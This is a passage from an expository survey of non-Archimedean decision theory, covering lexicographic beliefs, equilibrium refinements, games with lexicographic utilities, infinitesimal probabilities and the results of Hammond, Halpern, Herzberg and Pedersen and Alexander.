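The preferences determine p₁ uniquely, but usually not the later distributions, even when the list is as short as possible. For the bettor who favours heads, any p₂ that gives heads a probability above one half leads to the same choices, because p₂ matters only when a + b is the same for both gambles. The exact probability in p₂ therefore should not be read as a definite second belief about the coin.

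### Admissibility and conditional probability

The five axioms do not guarantee admissibility. If the die's list stopped at p₂, corners would have probability zero throughout, and the person would be indifferent to any prize that depended on the die landing on a corner. Blume and colleagues therefore strengthen state independence so that preferences between lotteries are the same given every state. Since some act is better than another, every state must then affect the person's preferences. The list therefore has full support, meaning that each state has positive probability somewhere on it.

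Full support implies admissibility. If x weakly dominates y, then x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every distribution on the list. There is also some state where x is strictly better, and x has a strictly higher expected utility under the first distribution that gives this state a positive probability. The person therefore prefers x to y, whether that distribution or an earlier one decides the comparison. Under the full Archimedean axiom, the person has only one probability distribution, and the strengthened condition would require it to give every state a positive probability.

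The theorem covers only finitely many states, but lists can also help in de Finetti's setting. A person who gave every whole number probability zero would accept a gamble that lost 1/n in state n. If they break ties with a second distribution that gives each state n probability 1/2^n, they refuse the gamble. No finite list can solve the problem for uncountably many states, such as the exact points where a bullet might strike a wall. Each distribution can give positive probability to only countably many points, so some points have probability zero in every distribution on the list, and a weakly dominated act can again tie with the act that dominates it.

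A list with full support also defines probabilities conditional on any possible event S. One discards each distribution that gives S probability zero and conditions the others on S in the usual way. A person who learns that the die has not landed on a face drops p₁ and considers all the edges equally likely, with the corners infinitely less likely. The new list represents their preferences given S, because acts that agree outside S get equal contributions from the states outside it.

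When the distributions overlap, two events can each be infinitely more likely than a third even though their union is not. Blume and colleagues call S infinitely more likely than T if any strict preference given S also holds given "S or T", whatever the acts yield in T. Suppose a coin can land heads, tails or on its edge, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) in p₁ and (1/2, 0, 1/2) in p₂. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but "heads or tails" is not. Someone with these beliefs prefers payoffs of (2, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), but prefers (1, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 0). Each pair ties under p₁, so p₂ decides, and the payoff on the edge can reverse the preference because p₂ gives the edge positive probability.

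A stronger Archimedean axiom excludes such overlaps. It divides the states into groups, each infinitely more likely than the next, and requires ordinary continuity within each group. Each later distribution then describes what the person would believe on learning that all the earlier groups were false. The game theorist Roger Myerson's conditional probability systems contain the same information about beliefs. But Myerson separates the preferences given each event from the overall preference, which remains Archimedean. Tickets A and B therefore still rank equally in the overall preference, so having a conditional probability for every event does not guarantee admissibility.

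### Subjective states and Savage's framework

Blume and colleagues take the list of states as given. *Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space* (Higashi and Hyogo, 2008) derives it from a person's choices among menus, from which they will pick an option later. The states are the person's possible future tastes. In the paper's example, someone with a peanut allergy used to love peanut butter and considers it infinitely unlikely that the allergy will disappear. They prefer a menu of an orange and peanut butter to a menu of the same orange alone, but they give up the peanut butter for an orange that is even slightly more likely to be sweet. Peanut butter matters only if the allergy disappears, and that state has probability zero under the main hypothesis.

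These preferences violate the usual continuity axiom for menus. Higashi and Hyogo require continuity only for indifference, so that if every menu in a convergent sequence is exactly as good as x, the limit is too. This axiom, the order axioms, independence and a condition that limits the relevant tastes to a finite number together yield a lexicographic list of weights on future tastes. The preferences determine which tastes enter at each level but not their weights, so the weights are not beliefs in the full sense.

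Cruz Sanchez (2016), in *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, adapts Savage's axioms to infinitely many states, without lotteries as payoffs. The person has a separate preference for each event they might learn about, and each preference satisfies a version of Savage's small-event axiom. There may be infinitely many levels of likelihood, and each can have its own utility function, so a person may become more cautious about risk when considering an improbable catastrophe. The theory must assume a suitable hierarchy of events as an axiom, whereas in the 1991 model the hierarchy follows from weakening the Archimedean axiom.

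### Choosing among equilibria

In a game, a player is uncertain about the other players' moves. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, give an example that amounts to two people each choosing low, medium or high effort on a joint project. The table lists a player's own payoff and is the same for both players.

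| Own effort | Other chooses low | Other chooses medium | Other chooses high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players choose low, both choose medium, or both choose high. Which equilibria survive depends on how each player ranks the likelihood of the moves they do not expect the other to make.

- Both low. If a player is certain that the other will choose low, low and medium both pay 1. But medium weakly dominates low, so a player whose list has full support chooses medium, and the equilibrium disappears.
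- Both medium. If a player is certain of medium, then medium and high both pay 2. Suppose they consider low the next most likely move and high infinitely less likely than low. They then choose medium, which pays 1 against low where high pays 0. With these beliefs, the equilibrium survives.
- Both high. High is the only best reply to high, so the equilibrium survives whatever the later beliefs are.

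The beliefs that support medium effort are open to criticism. Someone who expects medium effort from their partner loses 1 by choosing low and loses nothing by choosing high, so low is the worse mistake. If each player considers the worse mistake infinitely less likely, their second belief has to be that the partner chooses high. Against high effort, high yields 3 and medium yields 2, so both players abandon medium. When both choose high, the corresponding list is high, then medium, then low, and it gives neither player a reason to change.

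These two restrictions on beliefs correspond to well-known refinements of Nash equilibrium, which game theorists usually define by small mistakes, or trembles. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975) is a limit of play in which every move has positive probability. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) states the condition as a limit on each suboptimal strategy's probability, which must be at most ε, with ε shrinking to zero. Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) also requires worse mistakes to be much less likely than less serious ones. For two players, Blume and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when some beliefs with full support can sustain it, and proper exactly when those beliefs can also treat each of the opponent's moves as infinitely less likely than any move that is better for the opponent.

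Blending the list into one ordinary probability distribution connects it with trembles. If the list is medium, low, high, and p₁ gets a weight of 99% while p₂ and p₃ divide the remaining 1% in the same proportion, the other player chooses medium with probability 99%, low with 0.99% and high with 0.01%. Medium effort is still better than high, because the loss it avoids if the other player chooses low outweighs the gain it gives up if they choose high. For any finite set of options, small enough weights on the later distributions reproduce every strict preference that the list implies. So, as in Mononen's result about lotteries, lexicographic beliefs can't be identified from finitely many choices. With the list, though, a player can be certain, in the first belief, of exactly what the opponent does in equilibrium and still care about the alternatives.

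The later beliefs sometimes have to overlap with the first. In another of Blume and colleagues' games, the only equilibrium requires a player to be indifferent between two moves. If the player's second belief covered only the opponent's unexpected move, one of those two moves would be better than the other, so the second belief must also give some weight to a move the player already expected.

With three or more players, full support guarantees only a Nash equilibrium in which nobody's strategy is weakly dominated. For a perfect equilibrium, any two players must also share the same beliefs about a third, and the moves of different players must be independent in a strong sense. There must be blends of the distributions in the list, with ever smaller weights on the later ones, under which the moves are independent. Blume and colleagues call this strong independence requirement "perhaps not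 totally compelling", because a natural condition on preferences implies independence only in a weaker sense. *A Finite Characterization of Perfect Equilibria* (2021) shows that lists of a fixed length, which depends only on the numbers of players and strategies, are enough to identify every perfect equilibrium.

### Breaking ties between worst cases

*Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption* (Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi, 2016) calls lexicographic beliefs "a relatively standard tool" in this part of game theory. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) applies them to the design of auctions and price lists. A cautious seller who knows nothing about the buyers may choose the rules that maximise profit in the worst case. Often many rules tie by this standard, and some of them are weakly dominated.

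Kambhampati represents the seller's caution by a list of probability distributions, the first of which gives positive probability only to worst cases. If the list has full support, meaning that every case has positive probability in at least one distribution, the seller never chooses a weakly dominated rule. If, in addition, every less profitable case is infinitely more likely than every more profitable one, the seller compares rules by their worst profit, then by their second-worst, and so on.

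For a monopolist who offers different qualities at different prices, this strictest condition leaves exactly one price list, under which every type of buyer gets the efficient quality. With an ordinary probability over buyers, the seller often lowers the quality meant for buyers with low valuations so that those with high valuations will pay more. A seller with lexicographic beliefs won't give up any profit from a low-valuation buyer to do this, because the high-valuation buyer who would pay more is infinitely less likely.

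The result does not extend to every setting. When a firm decides whether to produce a public good, the efficient rule can earn it little revenue exactly when many people value the good highly. Those cases then come early in the firm's list, and the firm withholds the good in later cases to earn more in the early ones. If the cost per person stays fixed as the population grows, the firm eventually provides the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everyone values it highly.

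### Games with lexicographic utilities

Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so a finite game always has a solution with lexicographic beliefs. But Fishburn showed in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1972) that even the simplest games may have no equilibrium if utilities are lexicographic. Before then, several authors had repeated Robert Thrall's remark that such utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory".

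Fishburn's first example amounts to a game of hide-and-seek. The hider chooses the attic or the cellar, and the seeker searches one of them. For the seeker, finding the hider in the attic has utilities (1, 0), finding them in the cellar (0, 1), and not finding them (0, 0). The hider's preferences are the reverse. If there is any chance that the hider is in the attic, the seeker should always search the attic, so the hider should always choose the cellar. But if the hider always chooses the cellar, the seeker should always search there, and the hider does better in the attic. So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium, even if both players can randomise.

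Real-valued utilities would avoid this difficulty. If finding the hider in the attic were worth 99 and finding them in the cellar 1, each player would choose the attic with probability 1/100. If the attic were worth N, the probability would be 1/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. With lexicographic utilities, no real-valued probability works, because any positive value is too large and zero is too small.

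The seeker also has no strategy that is best in the worst case. Lowering the chance of searching the attic always improves the worst case as long as the chance stays above zero, but at zero the hider can safely use the attic. Fishburn gives another game in which neither player has such a strategy, and one in which both do but there is no equilibrium. When equilibria exist, they keep some of their usual properties. Each player does equally well in all of them, and combining the players' strategies from different equilibria gives another equilibrium. But Fishburn's overall impression is that game theory without the Archimedean axiom is "rather barren".

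A later result suggests that these failures are typical. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) proves that a randomly chosen game with lexicographically ordered payoffs has probability zero of having an equilibrium in which someone randomises. A player randomises only between moves that are equally good, which requires a tie at every level, and probabilities that produce a tie at one level will almost never produce one at the next. Lexicographic beliefs avoid this problem because the later beliefs are part of the equilibrium and can be chosen to preserve the ties, whereas the payoffs are fixed by the game.

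## Infinitesimal probabilities and utilities: keeping one expectation by changing the numbers

A preference that violates the Archimedean axiom can still be represented by a single expectation if the expectation can take values that are not real numbers. The usual formula, which sums probability times utility over the possibilities, works in any number system where numbers can be added, multiplied, divided and compared. If the system contains infinitesimals, one number can encode the several entries of a lexicographic list.

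### Arithmetic with an infinitesimal

An ordered field is a number system with the four operations of arithmetic and an ordering in which sums and products of positive numbers are positive. The rational and the real numbers are Archimedean examples. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, wants a non-Archimedean field that adds as little as possible to the real numbers. The construction starts with polynomials in a new symbol ε with real coefficients, such as 3 − 2ε + 7ε². A polynomial counts as positive if its first non-zero coefficient, starting from the lowest power of ε, is positive. Then ε is positive, and so is 1 − nε for every whole number n. No whole-number multiple of ε reaches 1, so ε is infinitesimal.

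One polynomial is larger than another if the first minus the second is positive. So a₀ + a₁ε + a₂ε² is larger than b₀ + b₁ε + b₂ε² if a₀ > b₀, or if a₀ = b₀ and a₁ > b₁, or if a₀ = b₀, a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂. This is the lexicographic order on the lists of coefficients. For example, 3 + 100ε is less than 3.001 but more than 3 + 99ε + 1,000,000ε².

Unlike lists, polynomials have a product, and allowing fractions of polynomials makes division possible. A fraction is positive if it is positive for every small enough positive real value of ε. The resulting field, written ℝ(ε), also contains infinite numbers such as 1/ε. Every finite member differs by at most an infinitesimal from exactly one real number, its standard part.

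Now take the person who thinks a coin is fair but breaks ties in favour of heads, and give heads probability ½ + ε and tails ½ − ε. A gamble that pays a on heads and b on tails has the expectation

a(½ + ε) + b(½ − ε) = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)ε.

The person therefore ranks gambles by a + b and breaks ties by a − b, as before. The bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails is worth 2ε, which is more than 0 but less than any positive real payoff. The rain ticket, which had no price for de Finetti's tie-breaking bettor, now has a price of 0.3 + ε.

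Division gives conditional probabilities. If a coin lands on its edge with probability ε, then the probability that it lands on its edge, given that it does, is ε/ε = 1. Multiplication is needed for compound lotteries, which are Hammond's main reason for wanting a field. Suppose one machine starts a second, and each almost certainly works but may jam. A conditional probability system can describe each machine separately by giving a jam probability zero. But these descriptions do not determine the probability that the first machine jammed, given that one of them did, and any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with them. If the first machine jams with probability ε and the second, once started, with probability ε², then the second jam has probability (1 − ε)ε² overall and is infinitely less likely than the first. If the second machine instead jams with probability ε once started, the two jams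 are almost equally likely.

### Infinite utilities

Infinite numbers can represent infinitely important outcomes. Suppose the graduate's research post is worth I, an infinite number, the teaching post is worth 1, and having no post is worth 0. A 21% chance of the research post is then worth 0.21I. A 20% chance of the research post and an 80% chance of the teaching post is worth 0.2I + 0.8, which is less, because 0.01I exceeds 0.8.

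Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, derives such utilities from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose that all but finitely many outcomes are ordinary, and call the others x₁, …, xₙ. Suppose also that a lottery with any chance of x₁, however small, and an ordinary outcome otherwise is better than every lottery over ordinary outcomes. Any chance of x₂ likewise outweighs everything that involves only x₁ and ordinary outcomes, and so on. If the preference is also complete and transitive, satisfies independence, and satisfies the Archimedean axiom among lotteries over ordinary outcomes, then a linear utility represents it. This utility gives ordinary outcomes real values and gives each xₖ the value Iᵏ.

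The proof starts with an ordinary expected utility u for the ordinary lotteries. A lottery that yields x₁ with probability p and an ordinary lottery y otherwise gets the value pI + (1−p)u(y). Of two such lotteries, the one with the higher chance of x₁ is better. If the chances are equal, independence reduces the comparison to the ordinary parts, which u ranks. Repeating the step adds x₂, then x₃, and so on. Without completeness, Herzberg starts from Aumann's theorem and obtains a utility that assigns a higher value to the better of any two ranked lotteries.

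This is simpler than Hausner's theorem but covers less, because each infinite level contains only one outcome. For example, it does not cover research posts in Lisbon and Oslo if neither is an ordinary outcome and they differ in value by only a finite amount.

Fishburn's game of hide-and-seek also regains an equilibrium if utilities can be infinite and players may randomise with infinitesimal probabilities. Suppose the seeker gains an infinite utility I by finding the hider in the attic and 1 by finding the hider in the cellar. If the hider chooses the attic with probability 1/(I + 1), searching either place is worth I/(I + 1) to the seeker. The seeker can make the hider indifferent in the same way.

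### Hammond's axioms

Hammond gives axioms under which a person's preferences determine infinitesimal probabilities. The options are Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries over finitely many states, but the roulette wheel may also have infinitesimal probabilities. Preferences satisfy the order axioms and independence, with any member of the field between 0 and 1 as a mixing weight. They also satisfy four further conditions:

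- Non-Archimedean continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then for some α in the field, strictly between 0 and 1, αp + (1−α)r is exactly as good as q.
- Reversal of order: only the lottery a person faces in each state matters, not how the results in different states are correlated.
- State independence: preferences between lotteries are the same in every state.
- State-independent continuity: within a state, lotteries with real probabilities satisfy the ordinary Archimedean axiom.

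Unless the person is indifferent between all options, these axioms yield a real-valued utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and exactly one probability for each state. Each probability is positive but may be infinitesimal.

The first condition is solvability with a larger supply of weights. It gives even the tie-breaking contractor a gamble exactly as good as a certain $50,000. If the contractor's utilities are 1 + ε for the $100,000 profit, 0.8 for the $50,000 profit and 0 for the loss, that gamble has a 0.8/(1 + ε) chance of the $100,000 profit, which is infinitesimally below 80%, and otherwise yields the loss. Hammond's last condition excludes this contractor, whose utilities are not all real, but allows the bettor who favours rain. For that bettor, the rain ticket is exactly as good as a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.3 + ε.

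In a companion argument, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond takes the infinitesimal probabilities as given and considers how a person should act in decision trees that contain them. He assumes that behaviour is defined in every tree, that a person who reaches a later decision chooses as they would if the tree began there, and that only the available distributions over consequences matter. These assumptions imply the order axioms and independence, but they do not require anyone to treat ε as infinitesimal. Someone could replace ε with 0.1 everywhere, maximise ordinary expected utility, and still satisfy them.

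Hammond therefore adds a refinement axiom. If one option is strictly better than another when the infinitesimal parts of the probabilities are dropped, it must remain better when they are restored. If the real parts are equally good, the independence axiom lets us remove them from the comparison and apply the refinement axiom to what remains, one power of ε at a time. The lexicographic comparison follows, and continuity has to be assumed only for ordinary lotteries.

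### Where lists and infinitesimals agree

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, counts two representations of belief as equivalent if they rank all real-valued gambles in the same way. With finitely many states, every lexicographic list of probabilities is equivalent to some infinitesimal probability, and every infinitesimal probability to some list. To turn the die's list for faces, edges and corners into a single probability, one takes

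(1 − ε − ε²)p₁ + εp₂ + ε²p₃.

To go in the other direction, from infinitesimal probabilities to a list, one separates the orders of magnitude. Probabilities of ½ + ε for heads and ½ − ε for tails are a mixture of a fair coin, with weight 1 − 2ε, and certainty of heads, with weight 2ε, so the list is a fair coin followed by certainty of heads.

Conditional probability systems, which match only the lists without overlaps, express less, even with two states. The standard part of every conditional probability is the same whether heads has probability ½ or ½ + ε, so a system of real conditional probabilities cannot record that the person favours heads. Halpern therefore rejects the philosopher Vann McGee's conclusion that infinitesimal and conditional probabilities "amount to the same thing". McGee based it on a theorem relating the two, and Halpern proves essentially the same theorem. But the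 theorem treats probabilities as equal when their conditional probabilities differ only by infinitesimals, and such differences can decide a choice.

### Infinitely many equally likely states

With infinitely many states, every list still has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, but some infinitesimal probabilities have no equivalent list. In Halpern's first example, which he credits mainly to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a whole number is picked at random, with all numbers equally likely. A person can bet on any finite set of numbers, or on any set that leaves out only finitely many. They prefer a ticket on any single number to nothing, and a ticket on a finite set with more numbers to one with fewer.

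No real-valued probability works, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1, and probabilities of zero would make the tickets worthless. Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, considers a prospect that pays a million dollars if any of a thousand such states occurs. With real probabilities, this prospect has an expectation of zero, the same as winning nothing.

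Nor does any lexicographic list fit:

1. The person prefers a ticket on the number 1 to nothing, so some distribution on the list gives the number 1 a positive probability. Let μ be the first distribution that gives any single number a positive probability.
2. All earlier distributions give every single number probability zero, so they cannot decide between tickets on single numbers. The person finds these tickets equally good, so μ must give every number the same positive probability c.
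3. Some whole number N is greater than 1/c. The first N numbers then have a total probability of Nc, which is more than 1. This is impossible.

The third step uses the Archimedean property of the real numbers, so it fails if c is infinitesimal. A set of k numbers can then have probability kε, and a set that leaves out k numbers can have probability 1 − kε. Since kε is less than 1 for every k, no contradiction follows, and the expectations match all the person's preferences.

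Requiring countable additivity does not restore the equivalence. In another of Halpern's examples, the states have probabilities

1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, …

The real parts sum to 1 and the infinitesimal parts to 0. To get a list, we would have to turn the infinitesimal parts into a second probability distribution. In the finite case, adding a large enough multiple of the real parts removes any negative weights. Here the negative weights are 4, 8, 16 and more times the size of the corresponding real parts, growing without bound, so no multiple is large enough. Halpern proves that no other list works either.

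When countable additivity is not required, conditional systems can also represent some cases that lists cannot. Suppose each whole number is infinitely more likely than the one before. A conditional system can represent this by giving the largest number in any finite set probability 1 conditional on that set. But a list would have to put each number's distribution after the next number's, so it would have no first distribution.

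### Hölder's theorem and power series

How many new numbers are needed depends on how many orders of magnitude a preference contains. If it contains only one, the real numbers are enough, by a theorem that Otto Hölder published in 1901. The version needed here concerns objects that can be added, multiplied by real numbers and completely ranked. Suppose that two objects keep their ranking when the same object is added to both or both are multiplied by the same positive number, and that no positive object is infinitely larger than another. Then every object is a real multiple of any positive object u. The same argument gave each gamble a price, but here multiples of u replace guaranteed amounts.

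Hahn's embedding theorem, which Hausner and Wendel proved for vector spaces, drops the Archimedean condition. It represents each object by a list of real numbers, with one place for each Archimedean class. Pedersen and Alexander turn these lists into numbers by assigning a power of ε to each class. The class that contains a sure payoff of 1 gets ε⁰, smaller classes get positive powers and larger classes get negative ones. An expectation is then a formal power series, a possibly infinite sum such as

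2ε⁻¹ + 3 − 5ε + 4ε² + …

Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, so it must be possible to add the exponents, but they need not be whole numbers. As in Hausner and Wendel's lists, the places with non-zero coefficients must be well-ordered, and a series is positive exactly when its leading coefficient is positive. These series form an ordered field.

Pedersen and Alexander use this to generalise de Finetti's theorem. First one chooses a standard of dominance, such as paying more by a fixed amount in every state, or weak dominance. A preference is coherent if no finite set of exchanges the person accepts leaves them with a dominated total, and if no such set that includes a strictly preferred exchange leaves them no better off in every state. The theorem says:

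When a linear space of gambles contains all constant payoffs, a complete and transitive preference over it is coherent if and only if an expectation with values in an ordered field extending the real numbers represents it. The elements of this field can be formal power series.

The proof treats equally good gambles as one object, which produces an ordered linear space, and then applies the power-series theorem with the sure payoff of 1 as the unit. If all the strict preferences belong to a single class, the only exponent is zero, so the series are ordinary real numbers. Hölder's theorem is this special case. With bounded gambles, the result is de Finetti's real-valued prevision.

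The gambles do not have to be bounded, so the St Petersburg lottery, for example, can have an infinite expectation instead of no price. The theorem also removes the conflict between finite additivity and dominance. Under weak dominance, a gamble that loses 1/n in state n must have a negative expectation, even when all states are equally likely. Any coherent preference extends coherently to more gambles, so the preferences about the random whole number can be extended to bets on, say, the even numbers, in more than one way.

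### Values that choices do not determine

An infinitesimal probability usually contains more information than the preferences it represents. In Halpern's example, restated here with two alarms, each alarm fails with infinitesimal probability ε. Both fail with probability ε² on one account and ε³ on another. The two accounts rank every real-valued gamble in the same way, because in both, a joint failure is infinitely less likely than a single failure, and only the order of magnitudes affects the ranking. But the failures are independent only on the first account, since ε × ε = ε².

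So preferences among ordinary gambles do not determine whether events with infinitesimal probabilities are independent in the usual sense. Halpern proposes approximate independence, which requires only that learning that one event has occurred change the probability of the other by at most an infinitesimal. Whether this condition holds is the same for all equivalent probabilities, but it can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Learning that the first alarm has failed leaves the probability of a joint failure infinitesimal, whereas learning of a joint failure raises the probability that the first alarm has failed from ε to 1.

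Hammond's probabilities are unique because the person also ranks lotteries with infinitesimal chances. If someone finds a bet on a joint failure exactly as good as a lottery with chance ε² of the same prize, their probability of joint failure is ε². But nobody can build a roulette wheel with such a chance, and Hammond observes that every monetary bet ever settled on precise terms has had rational odds. The uniqueness therefore depends on comparisons that a person can make only in imagination.

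The choice of field can also vary. Herzberg uses the hyperreal numbers, the field of non-standard analysis, although powers of 1/ε in the much smaller field ℝ(ε) would serve the same purpose. The usual construction of the hyperreals treats two infinite sequences of real numbers as equal if they agree on a "large" set of positions. For every set of positions, either the set or its complement must count as large, but not both. So either the even or the odd positions must count as large, with no reason to choose one over the other. Hammond considers this too counter-intuitive for decision theory and prefers the smallest field that suffices.

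### Sequences without limits

The numbers ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on are all below 1, but they have no least upper bound, because subtracting ε from any upper bound gives a smaller one. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … has no least upper bound for the same reason. Its upper bounds include 1, 1 − ε and 1 − 2ε. An infinite sum therefore can't be defined in the usual way, as the least upper bound of its partial sums.

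Halpern takes limits separately for each power of ε, so that 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … still converges to 1. But preferences can then reverse in the limit. Suppose state 1 has probability 1/3 − ε, state 2 has 1/3 + ε, and the remaining states have 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, which sum to 1/3. A bet on state 1 is better than a bet on any finite number of the remaining states, but worse than a bet on all of them. Lexicographic lists have the same problem, so it comes from allowing infinitely small differences, not from infinitesimal numbers in particular. These reversals could matter in game theory, where the standard proof that equilibria exist relies on continuity.

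Hammond uses a stricter definition of convergence, under which the terms of a sequence must eventually be closer to the limit than any given positive member of the field, however small. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … then does not converge to zero, because every term is larger than ε. A sequence of real numbers converges only if it is eventually constant. The field ℝ(ε) also has gaps under this definition, since a series such as 1 + ε + ε⁴ + ε⁹ + … has no limit in the field because it is not a fraction of polynomials. Hammond fills these gaps by allowing all power series with whole-number exponents, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the rationals.

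### Continuity in a new form

Hammond calls non-Archimedean continuity unsatisfactory as a basic axiom and derives it from two other axioms in the enlarged field. The first is mixture continuity with the stricter definition of convergence. The second is extended continuity, which can be illustrated by searching for the chance α at which a lottery that pays 1 is exactly as good as the rain ticket.

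The real part of α is the threshold 0.3. Any chance higher by a real amount is better than the ticket, and any chance lower by a real amount is worse. Extended continuity then requires that one chance of the form 0.3 + aε, with a real, be better than the ticket and another of that form be worse. This gives a threshold for the coefficient of ε. The same requirement at the next level gives a coefficient for ε², and so on. Mixture continuity ensures that the resulting power series is exactly as good as the ticket.

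Extended continuity is in effect an Archimedean axiom for each power of ε. It would fail if the ticket were worth 0.3 + √ε, because √ε is infinitesimal but larger than every real multiple of ε. So the theory allows infinite differences, but only in steps of a fixed size. Someone who doubts that all differences in value or likelihood are finitely comparable has no obvious reason to think they are spaced like ε, ε² and ε³.

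A larger field has room for more steps, but it does not remove the need for some condition of this kind. Suppose that a linear utility has values in a field, and that every member of the field between 0 and 1 can serve as a mixing weight. If x ≻ y ≻ z, the chance of x that makes a mixture of x and z exactly as good as y is a ratio of utility differences, as it is for real utilities. This ratio belongs to the field, so the preferences must satisfy solvability. The surreal numbers, a system devised by the mathematician John Conway, contain a copy of every ordered field and have room for any number of Archimedean classes, but a theory with surreal utilities and surreal mixing weights must still assume solvability or something that implies it. Pedersen and Alexander avoid the assumption by multiplying gambles only by real numbers, but then the preferences no longer determine the infinitesimal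 values.
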